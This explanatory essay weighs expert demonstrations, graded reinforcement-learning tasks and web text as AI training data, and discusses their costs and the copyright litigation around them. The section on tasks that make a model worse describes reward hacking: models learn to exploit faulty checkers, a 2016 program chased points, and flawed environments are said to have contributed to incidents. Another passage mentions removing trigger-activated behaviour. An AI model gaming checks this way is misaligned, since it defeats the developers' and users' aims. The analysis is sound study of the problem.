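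Selection has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *LIMR* (2025), training on 1,389 well-chosen problems worked at least as well as training on the full set of 8,523.

Gemini wrote every answer in s1, and people only designed the selection process. The result therefore shows how much selection helps, but not whether human authors add anything, because nobody paid mathematicians to solve the same 1,000 problems for comparison. The experiment also depended on an existing model that could already write the answers.

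### Raising the first success rate

Demonstrations have a second use, as preparation for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, using invented rates, that a model writes an acceptable memo on the builder's contract once in a thousand attempts. With 16 attempts per task, it would have a success to learn from on only 1.6% of such tasks. If a few hundred demonstrations raised its success rate to 5%, that share would rise to 56%, making each graded task 35 times as likely to be useful for training. A test right after the demonstrations would show almost none of this value, because a model that fails 95% of the time is still of no use to a client.

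In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, in which the developer uses computing power to find successful attempts and then trains the model on them. This works only if the model has some chance of reaching a solution, so Patel infers that developers need huge numbers of records of experts' work in every field and skill they want a model to master. As evidence, he cites job listings from the data vendors Mercor and Surge for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write due-diligence reports, and many other specialists. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

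If Patel is right, the phrase "a few thousand examples" is misleading, because a few thousand might be enough for one skill, but a developer has to cover thousands of skills.

#### R1-Zero

DeepSeek had already trained a model, R1-Zero, without any such records. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and automatic rules scored the final answer and the format. After about 5.3 million attempts, its AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its steps, though nobody had shown it how to check its own reasoning.

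This was possible because the model could already solve some of the problems, with a starting score of 15.6%. DeepSeek says the bulk text used for pre-training contained a great deal of mathematics and code. That text gave R1-Zero many worked solutions as demonstrations, so it could produce plausible attempts of its own. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

Other trials fit this explanation. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement. But a different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. A model's size matters, and the data it was trained on apparently matters too.

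Patel's premise holds, but the conclusion is too strong, because pre-training can supply the first successes wherever the web has many worked examples. Where it doesn't, another model may be able to supply them, as models did for the office tasks that NVIDIA got from a vendor. Some of the specialists in Patel's job listings write rubrics, which are not records of work. The listings show that developers buy this data, but not that they need so much of it.

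For work like the lawyer's memo, though, Patel's view may well be a better guide than R1-Zero's results. The web has few complete records of such work, and the result is harder to check than a numerical answer. DeepSeek itself had people help make demonstrations for tasks it could not score reliably, and it limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred steps.

#### The starting examples for R1

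R1-Zero was good at mathematics and unpleasant to use. It mixed English with Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and first trained it on thousands of demonstrations. It took these from R1-Zero's own successful attempts. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a model restyled the rest to match, and people checked the results. (The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the number at more than 100,000, but DeepSeek's paper speaks of thousands.)

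The scores at each stage show what the examples did:

| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality (ArenaHard) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Base model after the starting examples | 71.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Finished R1 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

The model trained on the starting examples was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the data set. The effect of the examples themselves, however, should be measured against the base model, which scored 15.6% in mathematics before R1-Zero's training. A few thousand examples raised that score to 59.0%, even though their main purpose was to make the model's output pleasant to read.

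R1-Zero, rather than the people involved, had produced the mathematical solutions over millions of attempts, and the examples passed them on to R1. Each example looks extraordinarily valuable only if we ignore the cost of the computing that produced it. The finished R1 also needed far more than the starting set. Later in its training, DeepSeek used about 800,000 more demonstrations, at least three quarters of them written by models.

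Starting from examples like these has since become common. According to the textbook, many developers begin with filtered and polished demonstrations from existing models before moving on to reinforcement learning.

### Does post-training add only style?

If the superficial alignment hypothesis were literally true, a developer would need only enough demonstrations to set the format, and spending on more would be wasted. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by fine-tuning open models on increasing numbers of examples in school mathematics, multi-step questions, coding and following instructions. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a financial interest in the result.

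Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would make accuracy 1.6 times as high. Each example adds less than the one before, and the formula must fail at some point because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling through the full training set of 7,500 mathematics problems. In the formula for the builder's case, 100 examples were enough to raise the first factor, while the second kept rising with thousands more.

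In the same study, the researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the same instructions as the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the other's in 0.24%, because the LIMA copy had learned to sound like a helpful assistant. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on multi-step questions, so preference tests don't always mislead. But they are poor evidence that 1,000 examples are enough, and LIMA's main evidence consisted of preference tests.

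These results weaken the hypothesis but don't quite refute it, because someone could still argue that the model had the ability to solve the problems all along and that bringing out all of it just takes more examples. No experiment can settle this without a definition of "capability".

#### How much information a model lacks

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model. In symbols,

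C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's parameters θ

C(T_δ) is the same quantity without the model, and the difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task. Under the hypothesis, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many hard tasks. Such a program can include a set of demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. It can also include a prompt or a small change to the parameters, so all three can be compared on one scale.

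No one can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built short programs and measured them to get an upper limit. About 151 kilobytes, roughly the size of one photograph, was enough for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks tested.

They also compared models before and after post-training. A pre-trained model could score well on mathematics, translation and following instructions, but reaching its best results typically took megabytes or gigabytes of added information. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough. These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Pre-training had made the performance possible, as the hypothesis holds, but reaching it took far more than a hint about format, and post-training had supplied most of the information needed.

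A short program can still take a lot of data and computing to find, just as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess. The measure counts only the length of the finished program, so a developer who learns that a model lacks 151 kilobytes of information about contract law still doesn't know how many lawyers' answers it would take to supply that information.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many examples it takes to correct unwanted behaviour in models of different sizes. In one test, a trigger in the prompt set off the behaviour. When the developer knew the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Larger models needed no more examples than smaller ones, although each example took more computing.

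Other behaviours did not respond so simply. Training on truthful answers also reduced a model's risky tendencies, by 16 percentage points on average, but training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, barely affected either truthfulness or risky tendencies. How much expert data a developer has to buy depends on such spillovers. A few thousand demonstrations of contract memos might serve for much of commercial law if they also improve tax advice and merger documents, but otherwise each kind of work needs its own set.

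## Why tasks with a way to grade answers are worth more than answers

A lawyer with a day to spend on the builder's case could write a few demonstrations or a graded task. The demonstrations give the model good memos to imitate. The task consists of only the documents and a way to score the model's own memo, but the model can attempt it hundreds of times.

### From one task to many signals

Suppose the model writes 16 memos and 4 of them pass, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a common formula for how much each attempt counts:

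A = (score − average) / standard deviation

Each passing memo gets a score of 1.73 and each failing memo gets −0.58, and training raises or lowers the probability of each memo's tokens in proportion to its score. If only one memo had passed, it would have received 3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. The lawyer's one task gave the model 16 scores to learn from. Twelve of them concern the model's own mistakes, which a demonstration can't address because the lawyer writes it without seeing those mistakes.

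The method is crude, because one score applies to a whole memo and training also reinforces any bad paragraph in a memo that passed. Wen and colleagues explain why the reasoning can improve anyway. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt passes, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Over many attempts,

average A for sound attempts = (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

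average A for unsound attempts = −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With invented values of c = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, sound attempts average 1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. The checker looks only at the final answer, but training still favours sound reasoning as long as α is larger than β.

### Reuse

A demonstration wears out quickly. After a few passes the model gives the lawyer's words a high probability, and more passes mostly teach it to recite them. With a graded task, the model produces new attempts each time, and the task remains useful while some attempts pass and others fail. If the success rate is p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both is

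1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If a model attempts a task 16 times, the chance that the attempts include both successes and failures is 99% when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, 56% when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time, and 15% when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. So the model can learn from a task during most of its progress from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. The model went through the whole set about every 16 steps, and each pass produced 16,000 new attempts to learn from.

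A task that is too hard for one model may suit the next. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) recommends choosing tasks that the model fails on a single try but solves in some of many tries, and retesting the whole pool as the model improves. Developers can also make old tasks harder. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40–70%, depending on the model's size, to 69–80%. Nobody had to write a new problem from scratch, but the largest gains may come simply from practice with chained problems.

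Demonstrations can also be reused for one model after another, which narrows the advantage of tasks. But a demonstration is limited by its writer's skill, so a model that already writes better memos than the lawyer has little to learn from imitating the lawyer's, while a good checker can still reward the model's best attempts. Tasks can lose value with reuse too, because a model that sees the builder's folder often enough may memorize the expected figure instead of working it out. A lawyer can delay this by changing the dates and amounts.

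These experiments used mathematics, and none compared tasks with demonstrations that took the same experts the same number of hours to make. The case for reusing tasks in professional work therefore rests more on how the method works than on measured results.

### How little a score reveals

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the computing it uses. In pre-training, a model learns from every token. An untrained model could gain up to about 16 bits from each, and a well-trained one perhaps 3 bits, since it can already predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. For long software tasks, Ord estimates more than a million tokens per attempt, or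 less than a millionth of a bit per token.

A pass or fail carries a full bit only when the two are equally likely. For a success rate p, the information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.81 at a success rate of 25% and 0.29 at 5%. If the 16 memos are 10,000 tokens each, the group yields 13 bits from 160,000 tokens. One pass over an 800-token demonstration offers about 2,400 bits at Ord's rate of 3 per token. The model would have to go through the task about 185 times to match it, so reuse alone doesn't make up the difference.

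But most of those 2,400 bits concern the lawyer's choice of words, while the 13 bits all concern whether the memos this model tends to write do the job. Ord accepts that some information is worth far more than other information, and that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn. The bit count therefore supports a good argument about the cost of computing, but it is a poor measure of a task's value.

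Ord also expects the shortage of information to make models narrower. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, from fashion to the politics of the Ming dynasty, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills it targets. Some evidence from *OMEGA* (2025) fits this view. Reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy mostly stayed near zero. If this holds for professional work, a task about penalty clauses is valuable for teaching a model to handle penalty clauses but adds little to its skill in tax.

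Partial credit lets each attempt provide more information. The rubric for the builder's case allows 16 totals, from −5 to 10, so a score can provide up to 4 bits. Ord doubts that a model can use more than a few bits.

### Grading work that has no single right answer

More importantly, rubrics extend grading to fields where no program can check the answer. Criteria that a physician writes in an hour can be used to score thousands of answers the physician never reads.

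OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this method on a large scale. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a model's final reply, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a reply might gain points for recommending emergency care or lose them for suggesting a dangerous dose. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. At the time, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 scored 60%.

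HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of score can also be used to train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using a model with 7 billion parameters and questions from medicine and science. They compared rubrics with a simpler method, in which a grading model gives each answer one overall mark. In the paper's first version, training with rubrics led to scores up to 28% higher, in relative terms, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

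Models wrote most of the rubrics for this experiment using a reference answer to each question, and the rubrics they wrote without one worked less well. The result is clearer evidence for detailed grading than for paying experts to write every criterion, since a good reference answer may supply much of what the expert knows. The result also comes from a company that sells this kind of data.

A rubric can reward only what its writer thought of. A memo with a better argument for the owner gets no credit for it if the argument isn't on the lawyer's list. And a memo could earn full marks by mentioning every item on the list without a coherent line of reasoning. These gaps matter more the longer a developer trains against one rubric, because the model gets better at finding whatever earns points.

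### The same loss and different scores

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much post-training as a whole can add. Kaplan compared models' pre-training loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the values:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
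|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its losses are not comparable with Anthropic's.)

GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o but predicts text only slightly better. The Claude models gained 10.5 points at the same loss. Kaplan chose these cases to argue that developers should not pace AI progress by pre-training loss alone, so the gap between prediction and scores may be smaller in other cases. The scores themselves look sound. Epoch AI's public index lists o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

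So post-training can add at least as much to these scores as a considerably better pre-trained model, but this does not show that human data accounts for the gain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes their progress to post-training and more computing for reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI increased that computing and changed its training methods. Part of the newer models' advantage also comes from the computing they use during the test, because they reason at length before they answer. OpenAI has not published how many of its training tasks came from experts.

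DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gain in mathematics without any demonstrations of reasoning, so a developer might raise scores at constant loss with little new expert work. The table contains no pair of models that isolates the value of human data. That would require training two copies of one base model with equal computing and the same method, one on expert-made tasks and the other on tasks made by a model.

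### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A higher score could mean the model has learned something new or that it more often does what it could already do. To tell these apart, Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2% before training. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Across the two problems, its pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

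Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During training on the set of 2,000 problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the starting models. By contrast, a distilled model, which learned from a stronger model's written solutions, solved more problems at every number of attempts. On this evidence, demonstrations from a better solver can add abilities that graded tasks cannot.

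The most direct reply is that a model with hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer may hit on it through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if a grading model also judged its reasoning correct. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky guesses probably don't explain everything. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to the hardest problems on a test of school mathematics, and found that the starting model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model.

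A more recent experiment gives the opposite result without that correction. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. It solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning, and one only before.

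Zhang and colleagues offer the best explanation of why the results differ. They pre-trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen, which is impossible with web text. The problems took 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but did not raise pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the researchers instead trained the models on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 on longer problems rose by as much as 42%. Pre-training already covers the material in popular mathematics and programming tests thoroughly, so reinforcement learning may have little left to add.

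Pre-training still limited what the models could learn from reinforcement learning. The same researchers also tested the arithmetic in a new setting, with a different story around it. When that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, the models failed to carry their skills over to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. They succeeded when it made up 1%, all of it in the simplest problems. Without a little bulk text on a subject, expert tasks on it can therefore have no value.

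Even a model with all the necessary skills may need help combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models that could reliably carry out every step of a problem separately sometimes learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. They improved substantially after a modest number of demonstrations of how to combine the steps. For the builder's memo, a model might be able to find the email, state the rule and calculate the damages, yet need to see a few finished memos before it can learn from the graded task.

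The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw seems to be real under ordinary training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studied 3,000 problems and traced the narrowing to those the starting model rarely solved. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare solutions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of training, that once strategies are specialised, any change that raises pass@1 must make success on some problem less likely. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), longer training may reverse the trend, because the model eventually turns to promising steps it had seldom tried.

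For a buyer of expert data, pass@1 is usually the more important number. A client who asks for a memo wants one good memo, and a model that writes one good draft in 256 is useful only if someone can tell which it is. Tests can often identify a working program, but picking out the right legal memo often takes the expert whose time the client wanted to save. A task that raises the success rate from 26% to 42% is therefore valuable even if the model learned every element of the answer in pre-training.

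### Tasks that make a model worse

Under the formula from Wen and colleagues, a task can also have negative value. If unsound attempts pass more often than sound ones, α − β is negative and training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

The builder's folder could have this effect. The correct figure is $100,000, because an old email shows that the owner expected to lose $4,800 a day. But a model that never opens the emails and multiplies 20 days by $5,000 gets the same figure. Suppose the checker only looks for "$100,000". Careless memos state the figure flatly and pass 95% of the time. Careful ones discuss what happens if the court strikes the clause down, which sometimes confuses the program, and they pass 80% of the time. If 30% of the memos are careful, the average score is 0.905. A careful memo is then 0.105 below average and a careless one 0.045 above it, so with every round the model becomes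 less likely to read the emails. (All these rates are invented.)

A wrong answer key can do the same. If the lawyer who wrote the task had overlooked the email and entered $16,000, the task would penalise every model that found the email. A plausible mistake like this is worse than an absurd one, because if the key were $7, every attempt would fail and the developer would waste only computing time.

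Such flaws are common even in tasks that experts have screened. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after professional developers had reviewed them. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that rejected working repairs, for instance by requiring a detail missing from the task description. The audit covered the tasks on which failure was most suspicious, so the rate for the full set is probably lower, but these 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it. The set is used to test models, but if tasks like these were used in training, they would mostly waste computing and at worst teach the model to guess at hidden requirements.

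The harm can spread beyond the task. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI described a program that collected points instead of doing what its designers intended, because its reward was badly specified. With language models, the concern is that a habit of exploiting checkers will carry over to real work. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's remark does not quantify their contribution. But if a few environments out of thousands can affect how a model behaves elsewhere, the harm they do could outweigh the value that many good ones add.

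Reuse makes this worse. A wrong demonstration adds one bad text to the training data, while a faulty checker that scores 16 attempts on each of ten passes produces 160 misleading scores. Checking a task before use is therefore worth more than checking an answer, and it adds to the price of a task. One safeguard is to grade the steps as well as the result. When Zhang and colleagues did this in their arithmetic problems, the models exploited the scoring less. In the builder's case, the lawyer could require the memo to cite the email sent before the signing. Careless memos would then almost always fail, and the task would reward the model for reading the same folder.

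## What web text costs

A law firm's blog post on construction contracts has four separate costs, although people call such text cheap because a developer can download it for nothing. The writer currently bears the first, the time spent writing the post, and the developer bears the other three. The developer has to find the post among billions of other pages and decide whether to keep it. It may need the firm's permission to copy the post, or else have to accept the risk of a lawsuit. It also has to pay for the chips that train the model on every token.

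### The writers' labour

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately set this "replacement cost" low. Their writers produce 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A thousand words then cost $2.14, a blog post of 2,000 words about $4, and a textbook of 300,000 words $642. (At this speed the paper itself would have taken about two hours to write. A footnote admits that it took considerably longer.)

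The researchers compared these sums with the cost of training each model, which covered chips, electricity and, for some models, salaries. Paying for the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4, but 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Eight of the ten companies they examined would have had to spend more than a tenth of a year's revenue to pay the writers, and three of those would have had to spend more than a full year's revenue.

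At the same rates, the 15 trillion tokens that a large model trains on today would cost about $24 billion. This assumes the usual rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, which gives about 11 trillion words. More realistic wages would make the cost far higher. By this method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or 80 cents a word. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would cost $9 trillion.

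The main weakness of replacement cost as a measure of price is that nobody would pay $9 trillion for text that already exists and costs almost nothing to copy. The law firm wrote its post to attract clients and may have gained them years ago. A developer buying text also cares about what one more page adds, which is very little when it already has 15 billion pages.

Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of recreating an equally useful data set, but they price one of equal size. Typists who never stop to think would write worse text than the web already has. On the other hand, a developer that paid by the word wouldn't order a thousand posts restating the rule on penalty clauses, so an equally useful set might be far smaller. For newer models, the calculation should also leave out synthetic text, which no person wrote.

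These objections are weaker against the paper's central claim, which is that developers ought in fairness to pay, regardless of what the market would charge. Kandpal and Raffel consider a programmer who reads a helpful blog post, speeds up the company's software and gets a raise. Most people would say the programmer owes the blogger nothing, and defenders of AI developers say the same about models. But a model that has learned from millions of blogs may threaten their readership in a way that one programmer hardly does. A more practical objection is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties from a model's revenue instead of payment in advance. Dividing those royalties according to usefulness would require far better methods for valuing single items than anyone has at this scale.

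### Computing

Of the roughly six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, two run the token through the model and four work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count. A model with 100 billion of them needs 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (both figures are assumptions). For a million tokens,

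time = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,500 seconds

cost = 1,500/3,600 × $2 = $0.83

Training on a page of 1,000 tokens costs about a twelfth of a cent, so training on 15 trillion tokens costs $12.5 million. That run would keep 10,000 chips busy for 26 days. The $12.5 million excludes staff, failed runs and the many smaller runs that a developer makes first.

Training on a free page still costs money, which is wasted if the page teaches the model nothing. Doubling the data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would cost another $12.5 million and, according to the scaling laws, lower the loss by only 0.007 to 0.015. The cost per page also grows with the model. It is ten times as high at a trillion active parameters as at 100 billion, and a tenth as high at 10 billion, so developers of very large models gain the most from leaving out poor pages.

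### Collection and filtering

Filtering web text takes more work than collecting it, because Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of pages, and a filter has to process all of them. The filter needs only about two operations per parameter for each token, because its parameters stay fixed. Suppose it has 100 million parameters and processes 20 tokens for every one it keeps. That takes 4 × 10⁹ operations per token kept, less than 1% of what training the large model takes. Filtering enough text to keep 15 trillion tokens would cost about $83,000.

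A better filter would be far more expensive. Running a model with 10 billion parameters on every page would cost $8.3 million, two thirds as much as the training. Developers therefore tend to remove obvious junk with simple rules, have a large model grade a sample of what remains, and train a small filter to predict the grades.

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used a large model to grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value. They then trained a small classifier on those grades, used it to score 15 trillion tokens, and kept 1.3 trillion of them. The scoring took about 6,000 chip-hours, which is $12,000 at $2 an hour. Finding out which filters worked was more expensive, because the team trained more than 70 trial models for FineWeb as a whole, using about 80,000 chip-hours, or $160,000 at the same rate. Engineers' salaries probably exceed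 both sums.

Filters also remove some good text, a loss that spending figures don't include. A classifier that gives high scores to pages resembling school textbooks could easily reject a badly scanned contract or a long forum argument between two lawyers, even though a model might learn more about legal work from either than from another tidy explanation.

### Permission

Most people whose writing is in the training data have received nothing for it, but some large owners of text have been paid. Kandpal and Raffel list The Atlantic, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley and Reddit among the companies that have licensed material to AI developers.

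The parties rarely publish prices. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data*, an essay written when GPT-4o was OpenAI's newest model, repeats a rumour that Reddit's contracts were worth about $60 million a year. It also reports that Reddit made up 3.4% of an early version of Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. That is roughly 100 billion tokens, so a year's fee would come to about $600 per million tokens, some 700 times the cost of computing. The contracts may well cover more text, along with a steady supply of new posts, so the real price per token could be much lower. The essay argues that the big developers were paying mainly because they could, to avoid lawsuits and to set a price smaller rivals would struggle to match.

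#### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known price for text is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit three authors filed in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which in American law permits some copying without the owner's permission. But he also found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library, whether or not it ever trained on them. A trial over the piracy could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

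ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that owners had claimed about 91% of them when the judge approved it. At that price, a 70,000-word book costs about $32,000 per million tokens. The full $1.5 billion would pay for the computing in the 15-trillion-token training run 120 times, but 482,000 books of that length contain only about 45 billion tokens.

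The $3,000 settles a claim about how Anthropic got the books, and its size reflects what a jury might have awarded, so it shouldn't be read as the price of a licence to train. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought the books and trained on them lawfully, which would have cost less than $10 million at an assumed $20 a copy.

The settlement also did not decide whether training on copyrighted text is legal. Alsup had already ruled on that question in his own case, and no appeals court will review the ruling because the parties settled. Anthropic's lawyer said it "remains the law today", but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

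Per million tokens, the costs so far compare as follows. The computing and filtering figures rest on the assumptions above.

| Cost | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtering with a small classifier | Under 0.01 |
| Computing | 0.83 |
| Reddit's licence for one year, if the rumour is right | 600 |
| Writing at the minimum wage | 1,600 |
| Anthropic's settlement | 32,000 |
| Writing at *Britannica*'s cost | 600,000 |

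#### Copyright law in late 2026

American courts have not settled whether AI training is fair use in general. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month as Alsup's ruling, another judge also found for the developer, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Both decisions depended on the facts of the case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

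By contrast, the first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material from its competitor Westlaw. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case did not involve generative AI. Ross's system retrieved passages from court opinions rather than generating text.

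The data in dispute in this case was a kind of expert data. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Ross hired a legal services firm, which produced about 25,000 training memos with a subcontractor. Each memo asked a legal question and graded four to six passages from court opinions by how well they answered it. To save time, the memo writers based their questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for each opinion. The court found that Ross had copied 2,243 of these without a fair use defence. It called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross and Westlaw had the same purpose of helping people find law. Ross could have written its questions from the opinions, which are free, and the court did not accept convenience as an excuse.

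Developers that pay experts to write training data may still have to pay for permission to use existing text. If a lawyer hired to write an example copies wording from a commercial database, the developer may be liable for it. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

A ruling with wider consequences may come soon in New York, where the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. By 6 November he had allowed 56 outside briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It said that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers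 probably was not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

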